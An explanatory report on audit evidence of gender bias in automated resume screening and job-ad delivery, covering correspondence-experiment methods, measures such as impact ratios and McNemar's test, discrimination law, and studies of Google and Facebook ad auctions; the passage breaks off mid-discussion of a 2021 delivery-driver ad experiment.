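# Gender bias in automated resume screening and job-ad delivery: the audit evidence on male-favouring outcomes

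## How hiring algorithms are tested for gender bias

Employers, job boards and advertising platforms use software to decide who hears about a vacancy and whose application a recruiter reads. This software is gender-biased when it treats men and women differently, or produces different results for them, for reasons unrelated to the job. Most people who test for this bias use a method that social scientists first developed to detect it in human recruiters. They submit applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the responses. This method is called an audit study or, when the applications are written, a correspondence experiment.

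### Where software enters a hiring decision

Software can affect people's chances of getting a job before they know the vacancy exists. An employer that buys a job ad on Facebook or Google chooses who may see it (ad targeting), and the platform then chooses who in that audience actually does (ad delivery). The platform makes this choice through an automated auction, based partly on how likely each user seems to respond. An employer can therefore target both men and women and still reach mostly men.

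Job boards such as LinkedIn and Indeed use their own systems to recommend vacancies to job seekers and to rank candidates for recruiters who search their databases. A candidate who appears on the tenth page of a recruiter's search results is effectively excluded and will not know it.

Once an application arrives, the employer usually screens it with software from an outside vendor such as Workday. Simple tools filter on keywords. Others learn from past decisions. A developer supplies old applications with the ratings that people gave them, and the program learns to predict the rating of a new one. If the employer has mostly hired men, the program can learn to score men higher, as Amazon found with a resume-rating system that it later abandoned. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read, score and write resumes, needs no old ratings. Gaebler, Goel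 and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that an LLM can grade candidates from a plain description of the task, much as a human evaluator would, and that this makes discriminatory output hard to predict.

Who runs a system also affects how easily outsiders can test it. Anyone can buy an ad and read the platform's report on who saw it, or send resumes to a publicly available language model, but a vendor's product inside an employer's hiring portal is much harder to access. Much of the evidence on resume screening therefore comes from general-purpose language models that researchers have instructed to act as recruiters.

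### The audit study

Employment statistics alone cannot show whether employers discriminate. A survey may show that women get fewer interviews than men with the same degree and years of experience, but employers see the whole application, so the gap could come from other differences that the researcher has no data on.

Some researchers tested for hiring discrimination by sending trained actors, matched in age, dress and manner, to apply for the same job in person. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describe three problems with this method. No two actors match in every respect an employer might care about. The actors know the study's purpose and may unintentionally act out the result they expect. They are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could drive the finding. Fictitious written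 applications avoid these problems. British researchers had been mailing them since 1970 to study the treatment of ethnic minorities, and Bertrand and Mullainathan brought the technique to Boston and Chicago on a larger scale.

The researchers took real resumes from job-search websites, removed the names, and replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. In most cases they sent four resumes per ad, randomly giving two of them distinctively White names and the other two distinctively Black names. They counted any phone call or email inviting the applicant to an interview as a callback. Resumes with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black names. Because the names were assigned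 at random, the difference can be attributed to them.

Auditors change so little because if the female version of a resume also had a different hobby or a shorter job history, nobody could tell which change the employer had responded to. But a name also hints at race, at age (names go in and out of fashion) and at the social class of the parents who chose it. Careful auditors try to account for these signals. Bertrand and Mullainathan took their names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, so that the applicants would seem to belong to the same generation, and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black names in birth records but which many respondents did not read that way. They also compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who had given their children that name,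 and found little relationship.

Pronouns and direct statements of gender avoid some of these problems but create others. Few applicants write "female" on a resume, and a line of pronouns may suggest the applicant's politics as well as gender. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger American experiment that added "he/him" under some male names and "she/her" under some female ones. Contact rates fell by a little over one percentage point, even though the pronouns added no new information about gender. The result was only marginally significant overall and not even that among the firms sampled throughout the experiment, so the evidence that listing pronouns lowers contact rates is only suggestive.

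Near-identical resumes are easier to test on software than on human recruiters. A recruiter who received the same resume under two names would notice, so Kline and colleagues had to vary the resumes and leave a day or two between pairs of applications. With a program that scores each resume separately, an auditor can submit thousands of pairs that differ by one word. The auditor still has to remove every clue that contradicts the intended gender. Gaebler and colleagues, who used real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, replaced names, titles, pronouns and colleges, and blanked out references to a husband or wife or to being a mother or father. They then asked the language models to state each applicant's gender, to check that the changes had worked. In most cases the answer matched the intended gender more than 90 percent of the time.

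### What human employers do

Judging a hiring algorithm requires a baseline, and the human baseline is less simple for gender than for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare men and women only in sales jobs, where women received slightly more callbacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kline and colleagues sent about 84,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, and employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. The average difference in contact rates between male and female names was almost exactly zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. But the gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points after correction for sampling noise. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Apparel shops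 tended to prefer women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended, less strongly, to prefer men. Even so, the team could identify with confidence only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

Many of these employers ran their hiring websites on outside vendors' software, so the "human" baseline may already include some automated screening. Kline and colleagues checked whether the gaps varied with the vendor and found little sign that they did, which suggests that screening algorithms did not produce the differences between firms.

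Occupation explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies. In *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalysed 57 audits from around the world that had randomised the applicant's gender. On average, women came out 1.2 points ahead, but the researchers consider this figure of marginal interest because it depends on which jobs the audits covered. They then broke each audit down by occupation and matched each occupation to its share of female workers. Their fitted line puts men about 3 points ahead in an occupation with no women and women about 5 points ahead in one with no men. It shows no gap where women make up roughly 37 percent of the workforce.

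The same pattern appears within the United States. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 American audits with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall. An occupation's share of women predicted the direction of the bias, but its pay, prestige and skill level did not. Men who applied for nursing jobs got callbacks at less than half the rate of women. Men who applied for engineering jobs got callbacks at a rate more than 50% higher than women's, but that estimate, like those for all the other occupations where men did better, rests on so few applications that it could easily be due to chance. The pattern was also clear only among White applicants. Black women got no visible advantage in female-dominated jobs, so an audit that uses only White-sounding names may not describe women in general.

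National studies loosely fit the pattern. In Sweden, *Gender discrimination in hiring* (Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna, 2021) found women ahead by almost 5 points across 15 occupations. The whole lead came from female-dominated jobs, with no significant difference in male-dominated or mixed ones. By contrast, research by Mladen Adamovic of King's Business School, reported in HRreview's *What discrimination do male applicants face?*, found that men received around 50 percent more callbacks in male-dominated jobs. In France, the Institute for Public Policy tested eleven occupations and found no average gap, but women were disadvantaged in the least-skilled jobs and favoured in managerial ones.

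Bias may also vary over time. Schaerer and colleagues (2023), in *On the trajectory of discrimination*, combined 85 audits from 1976 to 2020. According to the news site PsyPost, they found that bias against women declined while bias against men held steady. Audits of human hiring thus show a penalty for men in female-dominated work more consistently than one for women in male-dominated work, which appears when researchers pool many studies but only in some individual ones.

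An average gender gap near zero is weak evidence that screening software is unbiased. A tool could have the same average gap as large American employers and still prefer men for every engineering vacancy.

### Measuring a gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening program advances 20 of the men and 15 of the women. There are two common ways to express the difference.

The callback gap is the share of men advanced minus the share of women advanced, in percentage points. Here it is 20 − 15 = 5 points. A positive gap means the program favours men. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Here it is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, uses a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This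 program's ratio is below that threshold. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios.

The two measures can change differently when the cut-off moves. If the employer loosens it so that the program advances 80 men and 75 women, the gap is still 5 points, but the ratio rises to 0.94 and the warning disappears. If the employer tightens it so that 4 men and 3 women advance, the gap shrinks to 1 point, but the ratio is back at 0.75 because of a difference of one applicant. The cut-off also affected the results when Gaebler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real teaching applicants from 1 to 5. When only a top score counted as selection, women did better than men, though the estimate was imprecise. With a cut-off of 4 or 3, men and women did almost equally well. An impact ratio means little without the cut-off and the number of people who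 cleared it.

Neither measure shows whether chance could have produced the difference. For that, a paired design helps. Suppose now that the 200 applicants are really 100 resumes, each submitted once under a man's name and once under a woman's, with these results:

| | Female version advanced | Female version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Male version advanced** | 12 | 8 |
| **Male version rejected** | 3 | 77 |

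The totals are the same as before: 20 male versions advanced (12 + 8) and 15 female ones (12 + 3). But in 89 of the 100 pairs, the program gave both versions the same answer. Those pairs show that some resumes are strong and most are weak, but they cannot show a preference for either sex. All the evidence of a preference comes from the other 11, which statisticians call discordant pairs. The program advanced only the male version in 8 of them and only the female version in 3.

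If the program had no preference, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. Eleven tosses split 8 to 3, or more unevenly, about 23 percent of the time, so this result proves nothing. McNemar's test puts the reasoning into a formula. With *b* for the pairs that only the man won and *c* for those that only the woman won, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. For 8 and 3 it is 16 ÷ 11, or about 1.5. With ten times as many resumes and the same proportions, *b* would be 80 and *c* would be 30. The statistic would then be about 21.8, which is very strong evidence, although the callback gap would still be 5 points.

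The 77 resumes that failed under both names reduce the callback gap but don't affect McNemar's statistic. Adding another 1,000 such resumes would shrink the gap from 5 percentage points to under half a point. A program that rejects or accepts nearly everyone will therefore show a small gap, even if its close calls heavily favour one gender.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, on 48,048 pairs of profiles that differed in the gender of the name. The model advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The callback gap is therefore (1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048, or 1.92 points in favour of men, and McNemar's statistic is about 330, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is clearly larger than the average gap of zero that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers, but smaller than the typical variation between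 employers. However, many employers can use the same model, so its bias can affect far more vacancies than one company's bias would.

### Unequal treatment, unequal outcomes and the law

A name-swap test shows whether a system treats applicants differently when only their names differ, but not whether men and women fare equally well in practice. Neither different treatment nor unequal outcomes by itself makes a system unlawful. Reports on hiring software often confuse these three issues.

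Outcomes can differ without any difference in treatment. If the women in a pool have more teaching experience, a fair program will advance more of them. If the women are better qualified but the program marks them down, selection rates may come out equal, and the impact ratio will be 1 despite the penalty. Gaebler and colleagues computed impact ratios for their Texas applicants, but could not tell from those figures alone whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications, so they needed the name-swap experiment to find out.

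Passing a name-swap test rules out bias triggered by names and pronouns, but not bias through a proxy, a feature that indirectly reveals gender, such as a women's college or a style of wording. A program that deletes names and pronouns before scoring will always pass, because the two versions of each resume become identical, yet it may still penalise women through proxies. Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from their applications and found that language models could still infer the applicants' gender and race accurately, and that the removal hardly changed the impact ratios.

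British and European Union law similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. The closest American terms, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Unlike direct discrimination, disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive, although a court may infer the motive from the difference in treatment. In a disparate-impact case, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business.

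Kline and colleagues cite two cases that the EEOC brought in 2019. It sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test that allegedly disadvantaged women, which is a claim of disparate impact because everyone took the same test. It also took action against a retail chain after staff at two shops told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs, which is disparate treatment. A program whose answer changes with the name on the resume resembles the retail case. A program that marks down every applicant with a gap in employment resembles the trucking case if more women than men have such gaps, and whether it was lawful would depend on whether the employer could justify the criterion.

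Regulators use the four-fifths rule to screen for possible discrimination, not to decide cases, and a ratio of 0.75 can be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for the practice behind it. Kline and colleagues think that an employer who responds to the perceived sex of a fictitious applicant has nominally broken the Civil Rights Act, but they doubt that audit statistics alone would win a disparate-treatment suit. They also think an employer could cite an audit that found no bias in its defence but would probably need more evidence, because an audit can miss bias that appears only at the interview or among applicants whose qualifications differ from those of the fictitious ones.

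## Google career ads and a STEM ad that were shown to more men

Two studies from the 2010s found that career ads on Google and Facebook reached more men than women. In one, computer scientists created simulated users who differed only in gender and recorded the ads that Google showed them. In the other, two marketing professors worked with a careers website that showed an ad to both sexes on Facebook, and read Facebook's report on who had seen it. Both companies have since changed their systems, so the results describe how ads worked then. But the second study proposed that fewer women saw the ad because women cost more to advertise to, and researchers are still testing that explanation.

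### AdFisher and the executive job ads

In 2014, Google's Ad Settings page let people see and edit what the company had inferred about them, including their gender. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) varied the gender setting, much as earlier auditors had varied the names on resumes. They wrote a program called AdFisher to automate the experiment.

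AdFisher opened ten Firefox browsers at a time, with no browsing history or cookies. On the Ad Settings page, it set the gender to female for a random half of them and to male for the rest. All ten then visited the same 100 popular employment websites, so that they looked like job seekers. Finally, they loaded the *Times of India* news site several times, and AdFisher saved the Google text ads shown there. It did this for 100 batches, or 1,000 simulated users, and collected 43,393 ads. Because the ads changed over time, the researchers compared each browser only with the others in its batch.

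AdFisher trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the ads that 900 of the simulated users had received. The classifier learned which ads indicated a male or a female setting, so the researchers did not need to decide in advance which ads to look for. It then predicted the gender setting of the other 100 users from their ads alone and was right 93 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

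The researchers used a permutation test to check whether this result could be due to chance. If the gender setting had no effect on the ads, the classifier's guesses should match randomly shuffled "male" and "female" labels about as well as the real ones. AdFisher shuffled the labels within each batch a million times. The probability of matching as well as the real labels by chance was below 0.00005, even after a correction for the team's five gender experiments. Unlike many standard tests, the permutation test does not assume that observations are independent, which these were not, since all the browsers drew on the same advertisers' budgets.

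The two ads that best identified a user as male came from The Barrett Group, a career coaching service, and promoted executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. A few unusual browsers could not have produced this difference, because the more common ad appeared to 402 of the 500 male users and 60 of the 500 female users. The ads that best identified a user as female were for a generic job-listing service and a car dealer. Anupam Datta said the result "just came out of the blue" (Spice, 2015, *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online*).

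The finding depended heavily on that one advertiser. No gender difference was detectable in the ads shown to simulated users who had not visited job sites. Three more experiments in July 2014, one of which collected ads from the *Guardian*, gave accuracies of 55 to 57 percent, which could easily be due to chance. By then Google was showing the coaching ads far less often, only 48 times in a repeat of the original experiment, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male users, so the pattern may have continued, but there were too few for a firm conclusion. The experiment also could not measure how large the difference was for real people, about whom Google knew much more than their gender.

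### Why the researchers could not name a cause

Datta and colleagues could show that the gender setting caused the difference, but not which company was responsible, because they couldn't see how Google had chosen the ads that appeared. According to The Independent, Google responded that advertisers can choose their audience and that this one might have limited its ad to certain users or websites.

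Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) later examined the possible causes in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*. The Barrett Group could have asked Google to show the ads to men. Google's system allowed this, and the researchers' test ads suggested that its reviewers did not stop employment ads aimed at one gender. The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender and said it had sought people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. More men than women fit that description, so those criteria could have acted as a proxy for gender. But the simulated users had identical histories, which gave Google no reason to think the male users were older or better paid. If Google treated them as a better match, it must have relied on patterns it had found among real users.

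Google's system might also have learned that men were more likely to click on the coaching ads, or that women were more likely to click on something else. Other advertisers might have outbid the coaching service for ad space shown to women, as Google suggested. Any of these could have produced the same counts, and outsiders could not tell which one did.

### A STEM ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, removed one of these uncertainties by working with the advertiser, a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They knew that it had not asked Facebook to favour men. The ad showed a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". The site ran a separate Facebook campaign in each of 191 countries, targeting men and women aged 18 or over.

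The site at first offered up to 20 cents per click everywhere. At the end of each day it paused any campaign that had reached more than 5,000 viewers. In 29 countries, mostly wealthier ones, the ad had not reached that many people after a week, so the site raised its offer to as much as 60 cents.

Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2 million times to women, or 28 percent more often to men. The gap appeared at every age and was widest, in percentage terms, between 35 and 44:

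| Age | Shown to men | Shown to women | Extra showings to men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

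These counts probably understate the gap, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore also counted individual viewers, grouping them by age, gender and country. The average group had 616 viewers, and the groups of women had about 228 fewer than the groups of men.

### Interest, audience and local attitudes

Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that lower interest among women did not explain why fewer of them were shown the STEM ad. Lower interest could have had this effect because Facebook's system favours ads that users are likely to click on, but the women who saw the ad clicked more often than the men, at an average of 0.167 percent across campaigns compared with 0.131 percent. In a separate survey of 152 Americans, men and women rated themselves about equally likely to click. The conclusion is probably right, but the click rates cover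 only people Facebook showed the ad to. If those women were selected because they were likely to be interested, their click rate would overstate the interest of women in general.

Another possibility is that fewer women were on Facebook to see the ad. Researchers usually measure skew as the difference between the gender mix that saw an ad and the mix that could have seen it, so the result depends on the baseline. Lambrecht and Tucker cite figures showing that women made up 54 percent of US users and 59 percent of active users worldwide. They also report that women held only 44 percent of Facebook profiles worldwide, almost exactly their share of the ad's showings. None of these figures gives the gender mix in each of the 191 countries, so the size of the skew is uncertain.

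Lambrecht and Tucker also tested whether Facebook's system had picked up local attitudes to working women. They used World Bank data on women's participation in the labour force, girls' primary and secondary schooling, and an index of equal access and legal protection for women. Neither these measures nor national wealth predicted the gap between the numbers of men and women reached. The test was crude, because the index covered only 42 countries and the researchers grouped countries with missing data with those that scored below the median. When they counted the number of times the ad was shown instead of the number of people reached, two measures became statistically significant. The gap was smaller where more girls attended secondary school, as one would expect if local sexism were the cause, but larger where more women worked.

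### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation depends on how the platform's ad auction works. Each time someone opens a page, the platform ranks the advertisers who want to reach that person by how much they offer per click. It adjusts each offer for the estimated action rate, its prediction of how likely the person is to click or otherwise respond. If the person has a 1 percent chance of clicking, an offer of 20 cents per click is worth 0.2 cents per showing.

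Suppose a careers site makes that offer for everyone, and 100 men and 100 women each open a page, with a 1 percent chance of clicking the ad. The strongest rival offers 0.1 cents per showing in 60 of the auctions for men and 0.3 cents in the other 40, so the site wins 60. The auctions for women are the same, except that a homeware shop that sells mostly to women offers 0.3 cents in 15 of the 60 that the site would have won. The site therefore wins 45 and reaches a third more men than women, although it made the same offer for both.

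Even if women's click rate were slightly higher, at 1.25 percent, the site's offer would be worth 0.25 cents per showing, still less than the shop's. The site could win all 200 auctions by offering more than 30 cents per click, but software that buys the cheapest viewers would not bid that high.

The site may pay the same price for men and women even when women are more expensive to reach. If the winner of an auction pays what the strongest rival offered, the site pays 0.1 cents per showing for both sexes, because it lost all the expensive auctions. The STEM site's payments fit this explanation, as they averaged 12.1 cents per click for both sexes.

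An ad can reach more men than women even when rivals do not bid more for women than its advertiser does. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives an example in which one advertiser wants to reach only women and another wants to reach anyone. Each has 30 dollars and bids one dollar per showing, and the platform breaks ties at random. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the neutral advertiser has spent its whole budget and reached all 20 men but only 10 women.

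Lambrecht and Tucker checked whether women cost more to advertise to by collecting the bids that Facebook recommended for each gender and age group. The average recommended bid was 45 cents, and bids were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Between the ages of 25 and 44, the difference was roughly 10 to 12 cents. The gender gap in who saw the STEM ad was also large at those ages, but it was similar between 45 and 54, where women cost only about 3 cents more. To explain why other advertisers would pay more to reach women, Lambrecht and Tucker cite estimates that women control most US consumer spending. They also found that women who clicked on one retailer's ads were more likely than men to put a product in their shopping cart.

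They then ran small campaigns in the United States on three other platforms, and men saw the ads more often on all three. On Google's display network, 51 percent of showings went to men, 36 percent to women, and the rest to people of unknown gender. Women clicked more often and their clicks cost slightly more, which largely fits the price explanation. On Instagram, men received 86 percent of showings. Clicks from women cost nearly twice as much, but women also clicked less than half as often, so either price or predicted interest could have caused the skew. On Twitter, men saw the ad 27 percent more often, but the advertiser paid less per thousand showings to women than to men. That lower price doesn't rule out the price explanation, because the advertiser again paid only for the showings it won.

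*STEM and teens* (Cecere, Le Guel and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in a social media campaign aimed at high-school students in the Paris area. Girls received 25 fewer showings than boys on average but were more likely to click. When the ad was redesigned to reach more girls, the platform showed it less to everyone.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids suggestive because they could not observe Facebook's algorithm. They also tried running separate campaigns for men and women as a remedy, but Facebook rejected the ads because it did not allow job ads that excluded either gender. Google's *Update to Personalized advertising policies* (2020) introduced a similar rule on 19 October 2020. Google planned the change for the United States and Canada, according to its *Upcoming update to housing, employment, and credit advertising policies*. Such rules prevent an employer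 from excluding women, but also from setting aside extra money to reach them. A retailer can still pay more to show ads to women, which raises the price for other advertisers.

In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised small-business support on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. In 2024, a campaign set to maximise clicks had delivered 55 percent of its ads to men, counting only users whose gender Google had inferred. A second campaign, set to maximise further clicks on the agency's website, showed no consistent skew. In early 2025, the researchers tested separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets, which they could do because the ad was for small-business support rather than a job. In the click-maximising version, men still received 52.2 percent of showings because women cost more to reach.

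This is more direct evidence of a price difference than Facebook's recommended bids. But men had also clicked more often on the original ad, and Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the skew. The price difference shrank substantially when they added users of unknown gender to each campaign, so part of it may have come from the narrow targeting. In the experiments described in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Facebook job ads that faced the same competition from other advertisers still reached different mixes of men and women, which suggests that the platform's own predictions can also cause a skew.

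## Facebook's job-ad delivery, tested with equal targeting and equal qualifications

In 2019, researchers found that Facebook showed some job ads mostly to men and others mostly to women, even when the ads had the same budget and were aimed at the same people on the same day. The higher price of reaching women can explain why a single ad reaches more men, but not why ads for different jobs reach different audiences. Two years later, researchers found differences in the same direction between ads for jobs with similar qualification requirements. Both experiments suggest that the differences come from Facebook's predictions of who will respond to an ad. In both, men missed ads for some jobs and women missed ads for others.

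### How Facebook picks the winning ad

The highest bid doesn't always win Facebook's ad auction, because the platform ranks the ads by what it calls their total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's parent company, applies:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

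The formula includes the bid, the predicted chance of a response, and a quality score that rates the ad's content, including its picture and text. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids for each person on their behalf. Meta's software therefore controls all three terms, which the advertiser does not see.

In 2019, Facebook's help pages defined the terms differently. "Estimated action rates" meant how well an ad did with users in general, and "ad quality and relevance" included a given person's likely interest. In both versions, the ranking depends on a prediction about the person who might see the ad.

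That prediction alone can produce a mostly male audience. Suppose a haulage firm advertises for truck drivers to 100 men and 100 women and bids 50 cents per click for everyone. The quality score adds 0.2 cents. From clicks on similar ads, the platform predicts a 2 percent chance that a man will click and a 1 percent chance that a woman will. The ad is then worth 50 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 1.2 cents in an auction for a man, but 0.7 cents in an auction for a woman.

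The competition is the same for both sexes. In 40 of every 100 auctions the strongest rival ad is worth 0.5 cents, in another 40 it is worth 1 cent, and in the last 20, 1.5 cents. The firm wins 80 of every 100 auctions for men and 40 of every 100 for women. Two-thirds of its audience is therefore male, although it bids the same for everyone and no rival pays extra to reach women.

If the predictions are accurate, this skew also gets the firm more clicks. With the skew, 120 showings produce two clicks on average (80 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.01), while 60 showings to each sex would produce 1.8. Corpus and Koenecke cite research by Baumann and colleagues for the general point that when two groups respond at different rates, equal delivery reduces the system's performance, even if its predictions are perfect.

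A real platform may not use gender in its predictions, but it has other data that can act as a proxy for gender, such as the pages people like and the ads they have clicked. In *Automated discrimination*, an investigation by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Piotr Sapiezynski, a computer scientist who worked on the 2019 study, called the mechanism "inherently conservative" and said it "predicts that the past will repeat."

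### Eleven job ads with one audience

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested Facebook's role in ad delivery. They had no access to Facebook's code or data, so they spent more than $8,500 on ads as ordinary customers and read the reports Facebook gives advertisers.

Ali and colleagues first tested how an ad's budget affected who saw it. They ran the same ad repeatedly, with daily limits from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45 percent at high budgets. This fits the explanation that women cost more to reach, since an advertiser with a small budget loses the expensive auctions. From then on, they gave all the ads in a test the same budget and bidding strategy.

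The researchers also ran those ads at the same time and aimed the job ads at the same people. If more men happened to be online, or if shops were bidding heavily to reach women, it would affect every ad equally. The researchers therefore looked for differences between the audiences of ads that ran side by side, since a mostly male audience was not in itself evidence of skew.

Gender was easy to measure because Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, based on users' profiles. The researchers excluded the up to 1 percent of viewers with no gender on record. Facebook does not report race, so they inferred it from location. From North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they uploaded records for about 900,000 white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and about 890,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other areas. Facebook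 matched these records to accounts, and the researchers then counted a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. A difference between cities could therefore look like a difference between races, but this does not affect the gender results.

The job ads covered eleven occupations, from lawyer and artificial intelligence developer to janitor and taxi driver. Each occupation had its own headline, text and link to real vacancies. The researchers made five versions of each ad, with a photo of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no person. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with clicks as the objective.

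The audience for lumber ads was about 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent female, and the audience for janitor ads was more than 65 percent female and more than 75 percent Black. Ali and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of occupations, using a much stricter significance threshold than usual because so many tests would otherwise produce false positives. Most of the differences were still significant. The team tested housing ads in a similar way and found racial skew but little gender skew.

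The text, photos and link all changed with the occupation, so this experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. It also covers only the researchers' own ads. Another employer's ad for lumber workers, with a different picture and budget, might have reached a different audience.

The same broad pattern appeared in Europe. AlgorithmWatch's journalists bought ads for several jobs in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain. According to Journalismfund.eu, Facebook showed the ads for childcare workers almost exclusively to women and those for truck drivers almost exclusively to men in all five countries. Google's delivery also differed by gender, though possibly less strongly.

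### Pictures that only software could see

The skew could have arisen because Facebook first showed each ad to a mixed audience and adjusted delivery when one sex clicked more, or because it predicted the response from the ad's content before anyone had seen it. Ali and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics, which they expected to produce a strong skew without affecting anyone's job prospects.

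The researchers first removed the text and headlines from a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad and replaced the pictures with blank ones, leaving only links to a bodybuilding website and a fashion website. The bodybuilding ad's audience was 48 percent men and the cosmetics ad's was 40 percent men. Restoring the text and headlines changed little. When the researchers restored the pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75 percent men and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90 percent women.

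This difference appeared as soon as the ads started running. In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender mix of the two audiences had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had barely changed. Users' reactions seemed too slow and too weak to explain the reversal.

For the decisive test, the team chose five images that would stereotypically appeal to men and five that would appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was 98 percent transparent. The copies looked like white squares on a screen, which the researchers confirmed by aiming some of the ads at themselves. A program could still read the original pictures, because an image file stores each pixel's transparency separately from its colour. The researchers didn't make the copies fully transparent because Facebook's system would then have recognised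 them as identical and refused the duplicates.

The researchers ran ads with ten visible images, ten invisible ones and five blank squares, all with the same text, headline and link. When they targeted all adult users in the United States, men made up about 58 percent of the audience for ads with masculine images and about 44 percent for ads with feminine images. In smaller audiences built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43 and 39 percent. The invisible images produced much the same gender mix as the visible ones.

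The ads with invisible "male" and "female" images looked identical to people, so users had no reason to react to them differently. Software must have detected the hidden images and steered the ads accordingly. This is strong evidence that Facebook's automated predictions can skew delivery by gender before users respond. The test does not show how the software connected the images with men or women. Facebook could have used gender directly, or it could have shown the ads to people who had clicked on similar images, most of whom happened to be of one sex. The test also does not show how much of the skew in the lumber and cashier ads came from their images, since those ads also had different text and links.

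An employer's choice of photo can therefore affect who sees a job ad, even if the employer targets everyone. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) found that job ads picturing people of only one gender are easy to find in Facebook's public ad library, across many occupations.

### The qualification objection

Facebook could defend its job-ad results by arguing that men and women often have different qualifications. In the United States, 91.9 percent of truck drivers are men and 87.9 percent of nurses are women. A platform that showed nursing vacancies only to trained nurses would reach mostly women without considering anyone's gender. US law allows advertisers to target job ads by qualification but not by sex.

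The 2019 experiment could not rule out this objection, because its eleven jobs required different skills and the researchers did not know who in the audience had them. The objection is much stronger for nurses and doctors than for supermarket cashiers, who need little training before they start. But the cashier ads could not rule it out either, since Facebook might have favoured people who had worked in shops before.

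For *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) advertised the same kind of job at two employers, one with a larger share of men on its staff. People qualified for one job should be about equally qualified for the other, so a platform that selects people by qualifications should deliver both ads to the same mix of men and women. If the mix instead followed the gender makeup of each employer's existing staff, qualifications could not explain the difference.

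For delivery drivers, the researchers paired the pizza chain Domino's with the grocery service Instacart. They cite figures showing that 98 percent of Domino's drivers are men, while more than half of Instacart's are women. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, and the share may differ in North Carolina, where the vacancies were. However, the gap is so large that this probably doesn't matter.

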